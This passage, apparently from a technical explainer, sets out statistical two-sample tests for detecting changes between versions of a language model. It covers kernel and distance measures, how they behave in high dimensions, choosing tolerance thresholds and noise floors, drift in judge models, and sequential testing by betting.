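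If σ is tiny, every response is similar only to itself, and the kernel has the same problem as exact match on long texts. If σ is huge, every pair has a similarity close to 1, and the MMD is about 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. As a compromise, Gretton and colleagues set σ to the median distance between responses in the combined sample, but they call this a heuristic and leave the best choice open. *MMD-Flagger* (2025), which uses MMD to detect hallucinations, sets σ to the 25th percentile of the distances in a separate calibration set. Using a fixed calibration set also keeps σ the same across comparisons, so the MMD values are on the same scale.

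*Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020) cites a finding that a bandwidth above the median does not affect the power of the test. This is plausible because a wider kernel shrinks the noise floor along with the distance. But it cannot hold for every kind of change, because when the bandwidth σ is very large, the squared MMD is approximately the squared distance between the two average embeddings, divided by σ². A change in the spread of responses that left their average in place would become indistinguishable from noise.

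A Gaussian kernel also levels off at large distances. Take the harm scores from the W1 example, where the old version always scored 0.20 and the new one scored 0.12 on 90% of responses and 0.92 on the rest. With equal samples, the median rule gives σ = 0.08 and the squared MMD is about 0.73. If the severe responses scored 0.60 instead, W1 would fall from 0.144 to 0.112, but the squared MMD would still be about 0.73, because both 0.60 and 0.92 are many bandwidths from the other scores. This kernel and bandwidth are therefore a poor choice for a tester who cares how severe the worst responses are.

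The Gaussian kernel is characteristic only for the vectors it receives. If the encoder gives a safe and an unsafe instruction nearly the same embedding, the kernel cannot recover the difference. Embeddings also have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) examines how kernel tests lose power as dimensions are added.

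### Energy distance

Statisticians developed a similar measure from distances instead of similarities. The energy distance is twice the average distance between the versions, minus the average distance within each:

D = 2E‖x − y‖ − E‖x − x′‖ − E‖y − y′‖

In the harm example, the old scores are all the same, so the average distance between two old scores is 0, and the average distance between an old and a new score is W1, 0.144. Two new scores differ by 0.80 with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the average distance between them is 0.144. Therefore D = 2 × 0.144 − 0 − 0.144 = 0.144. D equals W1 here only by coincidence.

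Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2012), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, proved that the energy distance is exactly twice a squared MMD. The matching kernel is

k(x, y) = ½(‖x − z‖ + ‖y − z‖ − ‖x − y‖)

where z is any fixed point. The choice of z makes no difference to the result, since terms that involve only one of the two responses cancel. For scores on a line, the energy distance is also twice the area under the squared gap between the two cumulative distribution functions. That area was 0.072 for the harm scores, as the Cramér-von Mises calculation showed.

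The energy distance has no bandwidth to set, and its kernel does not level off as scores move apart, but using it is still a choice of kernel. Sejdinovic and colleagues raise the distances to a power q between 0 and 2, which gives a family of kernels, and report that other values of q can give more powerful tests than the standard q = 1. At q = 2, the measure is twice the squared distance between the two averages, so it detects only differences in the mean.

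### Searching for the function that differs most

MMD gets its name from another definition. Take a class of functions that assign a number to each response, average each function over both versions, and find the largest difference:

d(P, Q) = max over f in the class of |E[f(x)] − E[f(y)]|

Mathematicians call a distance of this form an integral probability metric (strictly, the maximum is a supremum, which a class may approach without reaching). Vayer and Gribonval (2021), in *Controlling Wasserstein Distances by Kernel Norms with Application to Compressive Statistical Learning*, describe W1 and MMD as two members of this family. Several other measures also belong to it:

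| Measure | Functions in the class |
|---|---|
| Difference in mean scores | The score itself |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 1 up to some cutoff and 0 above it |
| W1 | Any function whose slope is never steeper than 1 |
| Total variation | Any function with values between 0 and 1 |
| MMD | Weighted sums of the kernel's features, with squared weights adding up to at most 1 |
| Neural net distance | Any function that a given neural network can compute |

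In the yes/no example, the best function for MMD gives yes a weight of 1/√2 and no a weight of −1/√2. The function's average differs between the two versions by 0.2/√2 + 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.28, which is the unsquared MMD.

Gretton and colleagues explain that the class of functions has to be rich enough to detect any difference that matters, but restricted enough for a finite sample to give a reliable estimate. Total variation has no such restriction, so its class can include a function that equals 1 on every old score in the sample and 0 on every new one, and the distance can reach its maximum even when the model hasn't changed. W1 limits the slope of its functions and MMD limits their weights, which rules out most functions of this kind.

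Gretton and colleagues call the best function for MMD the witness function. Up to scale, its value for a response t is the average similarity of t to the old responses minus its average similarity to the new ones. A tester can compute it for every response and read those with the highest and lowest values, which are the most typical of one version compared with the other. Reading them helps to explain why the test raised an alarm.

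The neural net distance has no such formula. Richter and colleagues have to train the network behind their function φ, and training may not find the function that best separates the versions. But the network can learn a pattern that the tester did not anticipate.

With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is at most W1 divided by σ, because no function in its class has a slope steeper than 1/σ. A small W1 between embeddings therefore guarantees a small MMD, as long as σ is not also tiny. Vayer and Gribonval show that for kernels of this type, no general bound holds in the other direction without restrictions on the distributions.

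### Learned kernels

A fixed kernel can be a poor match for the change that actually occurred. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, illustrate this with two sets of points, each arranged in nine clusters with the same centers. In one set every cluster is round. In the other they are stretched, each in its own direction. A Gaussian kernel measures similarity the same way in every direction and every cluster, so it needs many samples to find the difference. Their solution is to train a neural network to produce the features:

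1. Divide the responses from each version into a training part and a test part.
2. On the training part, adjust the network to maximize the estimated squared MMD divided by its standard deviation.
3. Fix the kernel and compute the squared MMD on the test part.
4. Run a permutation test on the test part.

Step 2 divides by the standard deviation because multiplying a kernel by 100 makes the squared MMD 100 times larger without making the test any better. For large samples, the ratio of the squared MMD to the standard deviation determines the test's power.

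The split prevents false alarms from overfitting. A flexible network can find some feature that separates any two samples, even two from the same version, so the distance measured on the training responses would be large even if nothing had changed. The alternative is to retrain the network after every shuffle of the labels, which could mean a thousand training runs for one p-value.

### Training a classifier to tell the versions apart

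A more direct approach is to train a classifier to predict which version wrote each response. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) labels the items in one sample 0 and those in the other 1, shuffles them, trains on one part and measures accuracy on the rest. If the versions are the same, the classifier can only guess, and its accuracy should be near 50%. If it identifies 118 of 200 held-out responses correctly, the probability of doing that well by guessing is about 0.007, so the tester would flag a difference.

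An accuracy of 59% is easier to explain than a squared MMD of 0.08. The tester can also read the responses that the classifier identified with the most confidence. But as with any test of whether two versions differ, the difference it detects may be harmless. For example, the classifier could reach high accuracy just because the new version starts its answers with "Sure".

The tester has to decide how many responses to hold out. More training data usually makes the classifier more accurate, but leaves fewer responses for the test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive an approximate formula for power:

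power ≈ Φ((ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²))

Here n is the number of held-out responses, ε is how far the classifier's true accuracy exceeds 0.5, Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and z is 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate. If the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, the test has a power of about 41% with 200 held-out responses and 94% with 1,000.

They also tried the method on text, using it to distinguish conference papers on different subjects. For five pairs of subjects, with 138 to 394 held-out examples, the classifier test detected the difference every time. The standard MMD test had a power between 0.88 and 1. Papers on deep learning and neuroscience differ much more obviously than two versions of one chatbot, so these results are weak evidence of how well either method would detect a model update.

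Liu and colleagues show that a test based on accuracy is itself an MMD test. Its kernel is ¼ if the classifier assigns both responses to the old version and 0 otherwise, and the unsquared MMD is the difference between the accuracy and 50%. At 59% accuracy, it is 0.09. This kernel ignores confidence, so a response the classifier barely assigns to the old version counts the same as one it is sure about. Using the classifier's raw output instead of its yes-or-no decision keeps that information. A learned kernel is more general still, because training fixes only the features, and the test responses determine which combination of them best separates the versions. Deka and Sutherland (2023) note in *MMD-B-Fair* that this generality tends to produce better tests in practice.

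All the learned methods train on part of the data, which then can't be used for the test. A customer who collects ten responses to each of 25 prompts has 250 responses from each version. An even split would leave 125 of them for the test, while a Hamming or Gaussian kernel could use all 250. Developers can generate as many responses as their budget allows, so the split matters less to them.

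## What happens to these distances in high dimensions?

A behavior score is one number, but an encoder turns a response into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. With that many dimensions, the Wasserstein distance W1 between two samples of embeddings comes out far too large, even if the versions are identical. MMD comes out close to its true value, but that value may be so near zero that a test can't distinguish it from zero. A method can therefore be good at estimating a distance but bad at testing whether it is zero, or the reverse.

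### Why W1 makes samples look far apart

Suppose that a version's embeddings are spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and that a tester has n of them. Draw a ball of radius r around each sample point. Each ball fits inside a small cube with sides of 2r, so together the balls fill at most n(2r)^d of the volume. If r = ½(2n)^(−1/d), they fill at most half. The rest of the probability lies further than r from every sample point, and any plan that transports the full distribution to the sample has to move it at least that far. Therefore

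W1 ≥ r/2 = ¼(2n)^(−1/d)

In ten dimensions, this minimum is 0.12 for a thousand responses and 0.06 for a million. It holds however the points are chosen. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, credit Richard Dudley with proving that the error does shrink at this rate, n^(−1/d), when d is greater than 2. Halving the error then takes 2^d times as much data, which is 8 times in three dimensions, 1,024 times in ten and about a million times in twenty. For one-dimensional scores, it takes only 4 times as much.

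Embeddings often have many more dimensions than that. If vectors have 768 coordinates that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, two random vectors are about √(2 × 768) ≈ 39 apart. If a tester draws two samples of 1,000 such vectors from the same version, each vector's nearest neighbor in the other sample is still about 36 away on average. W1 between the samples is therefore at least about 36, although the true distance is zero.

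Now suppose an update moves every embedding by 5 in the same direction. The true W1 is 5, but the measured distance rises only from about 37 to 37.3. The shift is almost at right angles to the gaps between paired vectors, so their lengths combine as √(37² + 5²).

The measured distance is a very poor estimate of the size of this shift, but it can still be used to test for one. Weed and Bach prove that the Wasserstein distance between a sample and its source stays close to its average from one sample to the next. In the example, the standard deviation of the measured distance is below 0.05, so a tester who has measured the noise floor can clearly detect a rise of 0.3. Without the noise floor, a reported distance of 37 means very little. The distance also depends on the sample size, so two testers using different sample sizes could report different distances for the same update.

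### Intrinsic dimension

Weed and Bach show that the rate depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data vary. Points on a sheet of paper, for example, have an intrinsic dimension of two, even if the paper is crumpled up in three-dimensional space. An embedding with 768 coordinates may therefore behave like lower-dimensional data.

The error can also shrink at a low-dimensional rate when the data lie only near a low-dimensional surface. Suppose the whole space has a width of 1 and every embedding is within 0.01 of a five-dimensional surface. Under Weed and Bach's conditions, the error shrinks at the five-dimensional rate until the sample reaches about 41 million embeddings. Halving the error at that rate takes 32 times as much data, which is difficult but possible.

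The error shrinks faster still when the data are clustered. If the embeddings fall into m clusters of radius Δ, the error shrinks as 1/√n until the sample size n reaches m/(2Δ)². Beyond that point, differences within each cluster begin to matter. For five clusters, the limit is 12,500 responses if the radius is 0.01, but only 125 if it is 0.1.

Responses to a single prompt may well cluster like this, since a model might refuse in familiar wording or give one of a few standard answers. A tester can check this using only the old version, by measuring how quickly the noise floor falls as the sample size grows. If doubling the sample size lowers the floor by 29%, the data behave as if they were one-dimensional, while a 13% drop suggests about five dimensions.

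### MMD is accurate, but it shrinks

MMD compares average features, and averages are easy to estimate in any number of dimensions. If every feature vector has a length of at most 1, the average of n of them has an expected squared error of at most 1/n, whether the vectors have ten coordinates or infinitely many. The features of a Gaussian kernel meet this condition, because every response has a similarity of 1 to itself.

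Some researchers took this as evidence that kernel tests work well in high dimensions. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, by Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, argues that they had confused estimation with testing. An estimation error of 0.03 is small, but it is too large for detecting an MMD of 0.01.

The paper's main example has two normal distributions with a variance of 1 in every direction and averages that are a distance δ apart. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth σ,

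MMD² ≈ δ² / (σ² (1 + 2/σ²)^(d/2 + 1))

The median rule sets σ to the median distance between responses, here about √(2d). The squared MMD is then about δ²/(3.3d), so ten times as many dimensions make it ten times smaller. The noise in the estimate also shrinks, but only in proportion to 1/√d. This table shows the effect for δ = 1:

| Dimensions | True squared MMD | Power with 50 responses per version |
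|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 95% |
| 100 | 0.003 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.0003 | 14% |

The power figures are for a test based on the squared distance between the two average vectors, which is roughly what a kernel this wide measures. In 1,000 dimensions, about 320 responses per version would restore the power to 95%. For large d, the number of responses needed grows roughly in proportion to √d, much more slowly than the amount of data needed to estimate W1.

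### What counts as the same shift in more dimensions?

In the table, the shift has length 1 in every dimension count. Another natural choice is to move every coordinate by 1, which makes the shift √d long. Gretton and colleagues did this in one of their experiments and found that power fell only slightly as the number of dimensions grew. A researcher can make power rise, fall or stay level by choosing how the shift grows with the number of dimensions.

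*On the Decreasing Power* proposes a "fair" comparison that holds the Kullback-Leibler divergence constant as the dimension d grows, because this divergence limits how well any test can tell two distributions apart. In the normal example, the divergence is δ²/2. Shifting the mean by 1 in one coordinate gives 0.5 for any d, but shifting it by 1 in every coordinate gives d/2, which makes the distributions easier to tell apart as d grows. With the divergence held constant, the power of MMD fell with d at every bandwidth tested.

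A longer embedding may make a test more powerful if its extra coordinates contain new information about what the update changed, because that information increases the divergence. But an embedding can't hold more information about the change than the text it came from. Once an encoder has captured most of what changed, extra coordinates mainly add noise.

The paper also tested the median rule, which gave the highest power of the bandwidths tried when the data were normal and the kernel was Gaussian. The rule did badly with a Laplace kernel and data from the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. In 100 dimensions, the paper's formula gives a squared MMD about 500 times larger with a bandwidth of 100 than with the rule's value of about 10.

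However, the Laplace kernel in that calculation sums the absolute differences between coordinates, and this sum grows in proportion to d. The paper set the bandwidth from straight-line distances, which grow only with √d. If it had used the median of the kernel's own distances, the bandwidth would have grown in proportion to d, which the paper finds to be the best choice. The example is therefore a reason to compute the median with the same distance the kernel uses, not to abandon the median rule.

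A change in spread is even harder to detect than a change in the average. When the two distributions differ only in the variance of one coordinate, the squared MMD under the median rule shrinks as 1/d², compared with 1/d for a change in the average.

### What the energy distance can still detect

The energy distance is zero only when two distributions are identical, which makes it attractive to a tester who wants to look beyond averages. Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, show that much of this advantage disappears as dimensions are added. For ordinary Euclidean distance, and under conditions on the data, the energy distance approaches

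D ≈ 2√(V_old + V_new + ‖μ_old − μ_new‖²) − √(2V_old) − √(2V_new)

where μ is a version's average embedding and V is its total variance, the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. This expression is zero exactly when the two versions have the same average embedding and the same total variance. Chakraborty and Zhang checked the approximation on normal data in which the new distribution had twice the variance of the old. In 20 to 100 dimensions, the true value was between 98% and 100% of the formula's.

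The squared distance between two embeddings is a sum over coordinates. If there are many coordinates and they are only weakly related, the sum is close to its average. All pairs of old responses are then nearly the same distance apart, as are all pairs of new responses and all mixed pairs. The energy distance combines these three typical distances, which depend only on the mean and total variance of each version's embeddings.

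Suppose half the coordinates describe tone and the other half describe advice. The old version varies its tone a lot and its advice very little, while the new version does the reverse. If the average embedding and the total variance stay the same, the formula gives zero, although users now get inconsistent advice. A Gaussian kernel with the median rule has much the same weakness. When all the distances are nearly equal, the kernel is nearly linear in the squared distance, and such a kernel detects only differences in the average.

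This is a serious problem for using a distributional distance to find changes that averages miss, but it doesn't rule out the approach. An average embedding has hundreds of coordinates, so it can reveal changes that an average benchmark score misses. The result also describes a fixed sample size and a growing number of dimensions, so with enough responses, a test could still detect the small remainder that the formula leaves out.

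Real embeddings may not meet the conditions either. If responses fall into well-separated clusters, such as refusals and full answers, many coordinates change together and the distances are not all alike. The energy distance can then detect a change in how often each cluster occurs, even in an embedding with many dimensions. A tester can plot a histogram of the distances between an encoder's embeddings to see how much they vary, and therefore how closely the theory describes that encoder.

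Chakraborty and Zhang address this problem by changing the distance. They divide the coordinates into small groups, measure the distance within each group, add up the results and take the square root. With one coordinate per group, this gives √(Σ|xⱼ − yⱼ|). In high dimensions, the new measure approaches zero only if every group has the same distribution in both versions, so it would detect the swap between tone and advice. But it can miss a change in how the groups relate to each other. They also leave open how best to choose the groups.

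### Reducing the dimension first

A tester can also compress the data before comparing them. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways to do this in an early study, *Failing Loudly*. They altered two sets of small images by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing examples of one class. They then compressed each image to 32 numbers, or to the 10 class probabilities from an image classifier, and counted how often each method detected the shift.

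They then compared a single MMD test on all the numbers with a separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each number. The separate tests need a correction because running many tests produces more false alarms. At a threshold of 0.05, 32 independent tests have an 81% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0016 here.

| Data compared | Separate tests, 100 images | Separate tests, 1,000 images | MMD, 100 images | MMD, 1,000 images |
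|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pixels | 36% | 54% | 28% | 55% |
| 32 principal components | 36% | 54% | 38% | 55% |
| 32 random projections | 27% | 55% | 31% | 54% |
| 32 outputs of an untrained autoencoder | 33% | 56% | 43% | 61% |
| 10 class probabilities | 47% | 70% | 35% | 50% |

Separate tests on the class probabilities did best overall, despite the strict correction. With 100 images, compression helped MMD in every case. With 1,000 images, MMD did no better on principal components or random projections than on the original pixels, and slightly worse on the class probabilities.

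Any compression can hide a shift, because different inputs can produce the same output. The 32 principal components kept about 80% of the variance in one of the image sets, so a change confined to the other 20% would disappear. Rabanser and colleagues thought such cases would be very rare unless someone created them on purpose. That seems too optimistic for safety testing, since a harmful change might affect only a few words of an otherwise ordinary answer. Their methods also missed more shifts when fewer images were affected. With 1,000 images, separate tests on the class probabilities detected 84% of shifts that affected every image but only 54% of those that affected a tenth of them.

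*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) found that separate tests on class probabilities also worked well on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, but were slow because each test used the whole reference set. The paper's own detector reduces each image to the classifier's confidence, a single number, and checks whether the share of images above certain confidence levels has fallen too low. It used about 100,000 times less computation and was more powerful overall, but it can't detect a change that leaves the classifier's confidence the same.

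Both studies tested for changes in the images a model received, not in the model itself. They are useful evidence about compression and testing, but they don't show which compression method works best for comparing language models' responses.

### Slicing and smoothing the Wasserstein distance

The sliced Wasserstein distance avoids high-dimensional transport. The tester picks a random direction, projects every embedding onto it to get one number per response, and computes W1 by sorting. The tester then repeats this for many directions and averages the results. Because each slice is one-dimensional, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

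In the 768-dimensional example, slicing lowers the noise floor from about 37 to about 0.06. But most random directions are almost at right angles to the shift, so a shift of length 5 contributes only about 0.14 to the average slice. This contribution shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. When the coordinates are only weakly related, random slices of high-dimensional data also tend to look like normal curves, which differ only in their average and spread. Slicing therefore tends to miss much the same differences as the energy distance. Searching for the direction with the largest difference can help, but the search will also find differences that are due to chance.

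Entropy-regularized transport keeps all the dimensions and changes the transport problem instead. It adds a penalty, with strength ε, that favors plans which spread each response's probability over many destinations. The cheapest plan then depends less on exactly where the sample points happen to fall, and a fast procedure called Sinkhorn's algorithm can find it. The penalty makes even identical samples look different, so the Sinkhorn divergence subtracts each sample's cost against itself:

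S = OT(P, Q) − ½OT(P, P) − ½OT(Q, Q)

where OT is the regularized transport cost. For any fixed ε, the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, but the constant in front of that rate can grow exponentially with the dimension as ε gets smaller. At small ε, the divergence is close to the Wasserstein distance and needs similarly large samples. At very large ε, it becomes half the energy distance, with the weaknesses that Chakraborty and Zhang describe. A tester can choose a compromise between the two, but no value of ε removes both problems.

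### Nearest neighbors in text embeddings

*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) compares samples using only nearest neighbors, instead of averaging distances. Its test combines the two samples and counts how many points in the reference sample have a nearest neighbor from the same sample. With 50 old and 50 new responses from identical versions, the expected count is 50 × 49/99 ≈ 24.7. A much higher count indicates that the versions differ.

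The test was tried on artificial data with up to 2,500 dimensions, on distinguishing human-written from machine-written text, and on detecting hallucinations from a language model's internal activations. It was competitive with MMD and the Sinkhorn divergence, both of which ran out of memory at smaller sample sizes on the same GPU. None of these tasks compares two versions of one model, and activations from neighboring tokens depend on each other, unlike separately sampled responses.

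A one-sided test can miss changes in high dimensions. Suppose that embeddings have 1,000 coordinates and an update halves the variance of each one, so the new version's answers become more alike. Two old responses are about 45 apart, but an old and a new response are only about 39 apart. Almost every old response then has a new one as its nearest neighbor, and the count falls toward zero. Zakharov and colleagues reject only when the count is high, so their test would miss the change. A second test with the new version as the reference would detect it.

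### Choosing the direction in advance

If the tester knew which direction the update had moved the embeddings, the other dimensions would not matter. In the example with a shift of length 1, a test along that direction would have over 99% power with 50 responses per version, even in 1,000 dimensions.

A learned kernel estimates this direction from the data, but learning it takes data too. If the tester trains on half of the 50 responses from each version and uses the difference between the two versions' averages as the direction, a test along it will pick up only about 11% of the shift. The rest of the estimated direction is noise. A neural network could do better if it has already learned which features of text matter, or if the tester can collect many more responses.

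Rauba and colleagues reduce each pair of embeddings to a single similarity, arguing that estimating a full distribution over hundreds or thousands of dimensions is intractable. That is a good reason not to estimate the distribution, but a two-sample test doesn't require estimating it. MMD also uses pairwise similarities, and it still loses power in high dimensions. Using similarities simplifies the calculation but doesn't identify the directions in which the distributions differ.

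A behavior score, such as a toxicity classifier's output, limits the comparison to one chosen property. The classifier is already trained on other data, so the tester can use every response for the comparison, and estimating W1 between the scores has only the error of a one-dimensional problem. However, the test cannot detect changes that the classifier ignores. Adding scores for other properties reduces this risk, but each score then needs a stricter threshold, such as one set by the Bonferroni correction.

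## How is an alarm threshold set when every update changes something?

A permutation test checks whether two versions have exactly the same distribution of responses. After a deliberate update, we already know they don't, because fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the probabilities of at least some responses. A test with enough data will detect even a trivial difference, so whether a small change raises an alarm depends mostly on how many responses are sampled. Suppose an update moves the refusal rate on harmful requests from 90.0% to 90.5%. A standard test of two proportions at the 5% significance level would raise an alarm 7% of the time with 1,000 responses per version, 22% with 10,000 and 96% with 100,000.

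A more useful null hypothesis allows for some change:

H₀: D(old, new) ≤ ε, against H₁: D(old, new) > ε

Here D is the chosen distance and ε is the tolerance. Statisticians have studied such hypotheses for decades, and *Strong Gaussian approximation for U-statistics in high dimensions and beyond* (2026) cites a paper from 1987. Software engineers use the same idea. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) compares full distributions between releases and lets the engineer ignore differences below a threshold.

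The ordinary permutation test does not work for a tolerance null. Shuffling the labels shows how large the distance tends to be between identical versions, but the tolerance null also allows versions that differ by up to ε, so the test would flag many acceptable updates. One alternative is to compute a confidence interval for the distance and raise an alarm only if the whole interval lies above ε. In the refusal example, 100,000 responses per version give a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points, so there is no alarm with a tolerance of 1 point.

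*Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) recommends reading such a result as "within tolerance", not "identical". Even "within tolerance" claims too much when the sample is small. If the tester had seen the same rates in only 100 responses per version, the interval would run from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 9. There would be no alarm, but the true change could be several times the tolerance. A regulator who needs evidence that two versions are close should instead use an equivalence test, which makes "the distance is at least ε" the null hypothesis. A small sample usually gives too little evidence to reject that null.

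### Measuring the noise floor

Before choosing ε, the tester needs to know how much the measurements vary when the model stays the same:

1. Collect two separate sets of responses from the old version, with the prompts and sample sizes planned for the real comparison.
2. Score both sets and compute the distance between them.
3. Repeat this many times, and record the average distance and the distance that only 5% of the repetitions exceed.

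If a version refuses 90% of requests and we sample two sets of 500 responses from it, the two refusal rates will differ by 1.5 points on average, and by more than 3.7 points 5% of the time. A measured shift of 3 points between versions could therefore easily come from sampling alone.

Most of this noise usually comes from random sampling. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent each prompt 20 or 30 times to each of two small models. At temperature 0.7, almost every response was new. At temperature 0, the number of distinct responses as a share of runs was still 24% for GPT-4o mini, which Nicholson used through an API, and 9% for a Llama model on a local machine. A perfectly repeatable model would score 3% to 5%, because it gives one distinct response in 20 or 30 runs.

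Much of the variation at temperature 0 comes from batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers. Because computers round their results, a different order can give a slightly different total, which is enough to change the most probable token when two tokens are nearly tied. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 requests at temperature 0 for information about the physicist Richard Feynman produced 80 different responses from a large Qwen model. The first 102 tokens were always the same, and then 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that keeps the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical, but in a separate speed test generation took at least 60% longer.

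Hardware is another source of noise. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always choosing the most probable token. In a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation across the 12 setups of 9 percentage points on a set of competition mathematics problems and 1 point on a larger set of 500 problems. The variation almost disappeared in 32-bit arithmetic. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab's fix does not remove differences between types of GPU, and proposes a method that does.

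The tolerance ε doesn't need to cover random sampling noise, because larger samples reduce that noise and the significance threshold already accounts for it. A systematic difference between two types of GPU doesn't shrink with more data, so a developer who considers it harmless has to include it in ε. A tester who measures the noise floor on one machine in one afternoon will underestimate it for a service that runs on many machines. Alternating requests between the two versions also helps, because both then run under the same mix of server loads.

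The scorer also adds noise, because a judge model can label the same response differently from one run to the next. When Richter and colleagues added random noise to their toxicity scores, their test needed more samples but eventually reached the same detection rates. Random scoring errors that affect both versions equally reduce the test's power but don't cause extra false alarms. A change in the scorer between the two measurements is a much bigger problem.

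### Why the scorer has to stay the same

In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty AI models review papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Given the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended accepting 62% of 183 randomly chosen papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 recommended accepting only 10% of them. On 60 papers, the share fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. No paper moved from reject to accept in either comparison.

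Suppose these models were safety judges, and a team scored its old chatbot with the earlier judge and its new one with the later judge. On pass/fail scores, the Wasserstein distance W1 equals the difference in pass rates, so it would be 0.52 for the Claude pair even if both chatbots gave identical responses. Comparing the scores on each prompt would give the same figure. Measuring the noise floor with a single judge would not reveal the problem either. When Guo reran each of these four models on a sample of up to 24 papers, the verdict changed on only one to five papers.

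When Guo told the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted, the gap between the Claude versions was still 79 points on the smaller sample. Part of the drop came from the written critiques. A third model, GPT-6.1 Sol, rated both Claude versions' critiques with the scores removed. It put over a third of the older version's critiques on the accept side, but only 1% of the newer version's. So a team could still see a large shift if its judge writes an explanation and a fixed rule converts that explanation into a score.

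Guo recommends keeping the reviewer's version fixed and, whenever it does change, checking any threshold against human decisions. For a comparison of model versions, the simplest precaution is to store the responses as well as the scores. If the judge has to change, the tester can rescore both versions' responses with the new one.

Rescoring is not enough if the new judge is worse. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared old and new versions of three open-weight judges on research proposals. One Qwen update mainly made the judge more lenient. After a Mistral update, the judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each. If a safety judge did this, the noise floor and the distance after a real regression would both be close to zero, so almost any two versions would look alike. Zhang and Yang propose first testing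 a new judge on a fixed set of examples, using about 200 calls, to see whether its scores have merely shifted, or have changed order or collapsed.

The encoder has to stay the same too. Two encoders can assign unrelated coordinates to the same text, so a distance between their embeddings has no useful meaning.

When the judge is behind an API, its provider may change it without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the current judge regularly rescore a set of anchors, which are fixed responses with human scores. A change in the monitored product can't affect the anchors, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. Li tested this by switching the judge from one Gemini model to a slightly more lenient one. With 200 anchors and one anchor rescored for every five items in the stream, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50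 anchors and one rescored for every twenty items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each.

### What repeated checking does to false alarms

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to one test. A team that collects fresh responses and tests them every hour will average 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 false alarms a day if the model never changes. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%.

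Adding each new batch to the old data and testing again has a similar problem. The p-value fluctuates as data arrive, and every check is another chance for it to fall below 0.05. Li applied a common monitoring method, which repeats a 5% test on the most recent anchor scores whenever a new score arrives. It raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% from the other. Richter and colleagues made a similar comparison for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, but their evidence is weak because repeated testing produced at most 2 false alarms in 24 runs for each model, compared with at most 1 for their own method.

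A team could use the Bonferroni correction, which for 24 checks requires a p-value below about 0.002 each time. But this lowers the power of every check and requires the team to decide in advance when monitoring will end.

### Testing by betting

Testing by betting lets the tester check the result after every response and stop at any time. A hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the two versions differ by more than the tolerance. The tester sets the payoffs so that the gambler can't expect to make money if the null hypothesis is true, so a large fortune is evidence against it.

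In each round t, the gambler's wealth W is multiplied by a betting score S:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × Sₜ, starting from W₀ = 1

The score can't be negative, and under the null hypothesis its expected value is at most 1, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Statisticians call a number with these properties an e-value. The tester rejects the null hypothesis as soon as wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate. For a 5% test, the threshold is $20.

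Ville's inequality, published in 1939, provides the guarantee:

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α, if the null hypothesis is true

Suppose many gamblers play this game against an unchanged model, and each stops on reaching $20. No rule for when to stop can make an unfavorable game profitable, so their average wealth can't exceed $1. If 6% of them reached $20, those gamblers alone would bring the average to $1.20. So at most 5% can ever reach it, however long they play and however often they check. In Li's experiments, a betting test with a 10% limit on false alarms raised them on 3% of the unchanged streams.

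The limit applies to each test separately, so a team that starts a new 5% test for each weekly release could still average up to 2.6 false alarms a year.

### The bet that Richter and colleagues use

Richter and colleagues use a small neural network φ to decide how to bet. Their test works as follows:

1. Set the wealth to 1.
2. Send a new prompt to both versions and score the responses. Call the old version's score b and the new version's score b′.
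3. Compute the betting score S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε).
4. Multiply the wealth by S, and raise an alarm if it has reached 1/α.
5. Otherwise, retrain φ on all the scores so far and return to step 2.

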